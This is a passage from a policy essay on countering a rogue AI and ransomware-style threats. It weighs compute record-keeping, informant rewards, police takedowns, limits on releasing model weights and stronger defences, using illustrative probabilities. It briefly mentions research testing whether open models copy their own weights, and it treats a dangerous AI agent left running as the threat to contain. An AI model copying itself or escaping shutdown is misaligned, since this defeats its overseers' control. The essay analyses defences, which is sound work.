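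The privacy objection is stronger when companies have to keep records about everyone. TechTarget reports that many countries have no such requirement, which Europol regards as a gap because evidence can disappear before investigators ask for it. But in 2014 the EU's highest court struck down a law requiring telephone and internet companies to keep data on all their customers, because it interfered too much with privacy. Counting chip-hours for only the largest customers is easier to defend, but it would miss nearly everyone in case B. Reporting requirements may also favour big cloud companies, which can spread the cost of compliance over many more customers.

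Rewards for informants cost less and require no general surveillance. If 20 people know about a project and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 88%. That chance would be much lower for a loyal team. Large rewards may also attract false tips, which could harm honest researchers whose work looks suspicious to a colleague.

Meurs and colleagues recommend frequent small interventions, which have the advantage of speed. In their data, leak-site takedowns came an average of 197 days after a group's first published victim, compared with 399 days for arrests and 727 for sanctions. There were only four to seven cases of each, so the averages are rough. German police now disable criminal infrastructure several times a year, according to heise online's *BKA cybercrime situation*.

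More frequent action has not yet reduced ransomware overall. TechRadar's *Takedowns and arrests didn't slow down ransomware in 2025* reports data from the security company Emsisoft showing continued growth. The BKA reports that Akira and SafePay largely filled the gap left by groups that had closed. Growth might have been faster without the interventions. Against a rogue AI, such actions could repeatedly interrupt a criminal service, but 197 days is a very long time to leave a dangerous agent running. Each action also risks a mistake like Microsoft's takeover of No-IP, and acting quickly and often leaves less time to check for mistakes.

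Limits on releasing weights would take effect before any of these steps begin. MIRI supports them because it expects the open release of highly capable models to greatly increase misuse, including for biological weapons. It would also restrict the publication of research that makes powerful AI cheaper to train. Opponents answer that outsiders need open models to study AI and to avoid depending on a few companies. Palisade, for instance, needed the open Qwen models to test whether models copy their own weights. In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restrictions and recommended monitoring the risks instead.

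The evidence of danger is much stronger now that open-weight models can carry out complete cyberattacks. However, limits in one country would achieve little. If American law restricted American models, a developer could still download Kimi K3.1 Pro from China. Governments also can't recall models that people already have. An international limit on the most dangerous future models would be more useful, but it would give a few governments and companies great power over the technology. MIRI acknowledges that this could help authoritarian rule take hold. It considers the risk relatively low if countries build the off switch together, but that assumes more trust than countries have shown in the negotiations over cybercrime.

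Strengthening defences doesn't require finding the developer. The FBI has moved in this direction with Operation Winter SHIELD, which solomonh's *The Ransomware Task Force report five years later* describes as an effort to make systems harder to exploit instead of relying on the response afterwards. Eoyang and colleagues were wary of relying too heavily on defence. They argued that American policy tended to blame victims, that a determined attacker eventually gets in, and that the government should put more effort into investigation and diplomacy.

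Ransomware payments offer some support for both views. Among companies that the incident-response firm Coveware dealt with, the share that paid fell from 49% in 2021 to 24% in 2025, according to the BKA. Victims who can restore their own data have less reason to pay. But total payments recorded in Germany nearly doubled in 2025, because those who paid gave much more. About 90% of the attacks there hit small and medium-sized companies, which often can't afford a security team, so governments would probably have to pay for some protection.

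The effects of better defences and better policing multiply. Suppose there are ten attempts, the authorities have a 90% chance of stopping each one, and one in five of those that get through would be catastrophic. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 18%. If better defences halve the share that would be catastrophic, the chance falls to just under 10%. If the authorities also raise their chance of stopping each attempt to 95%, it falls to about 5%.
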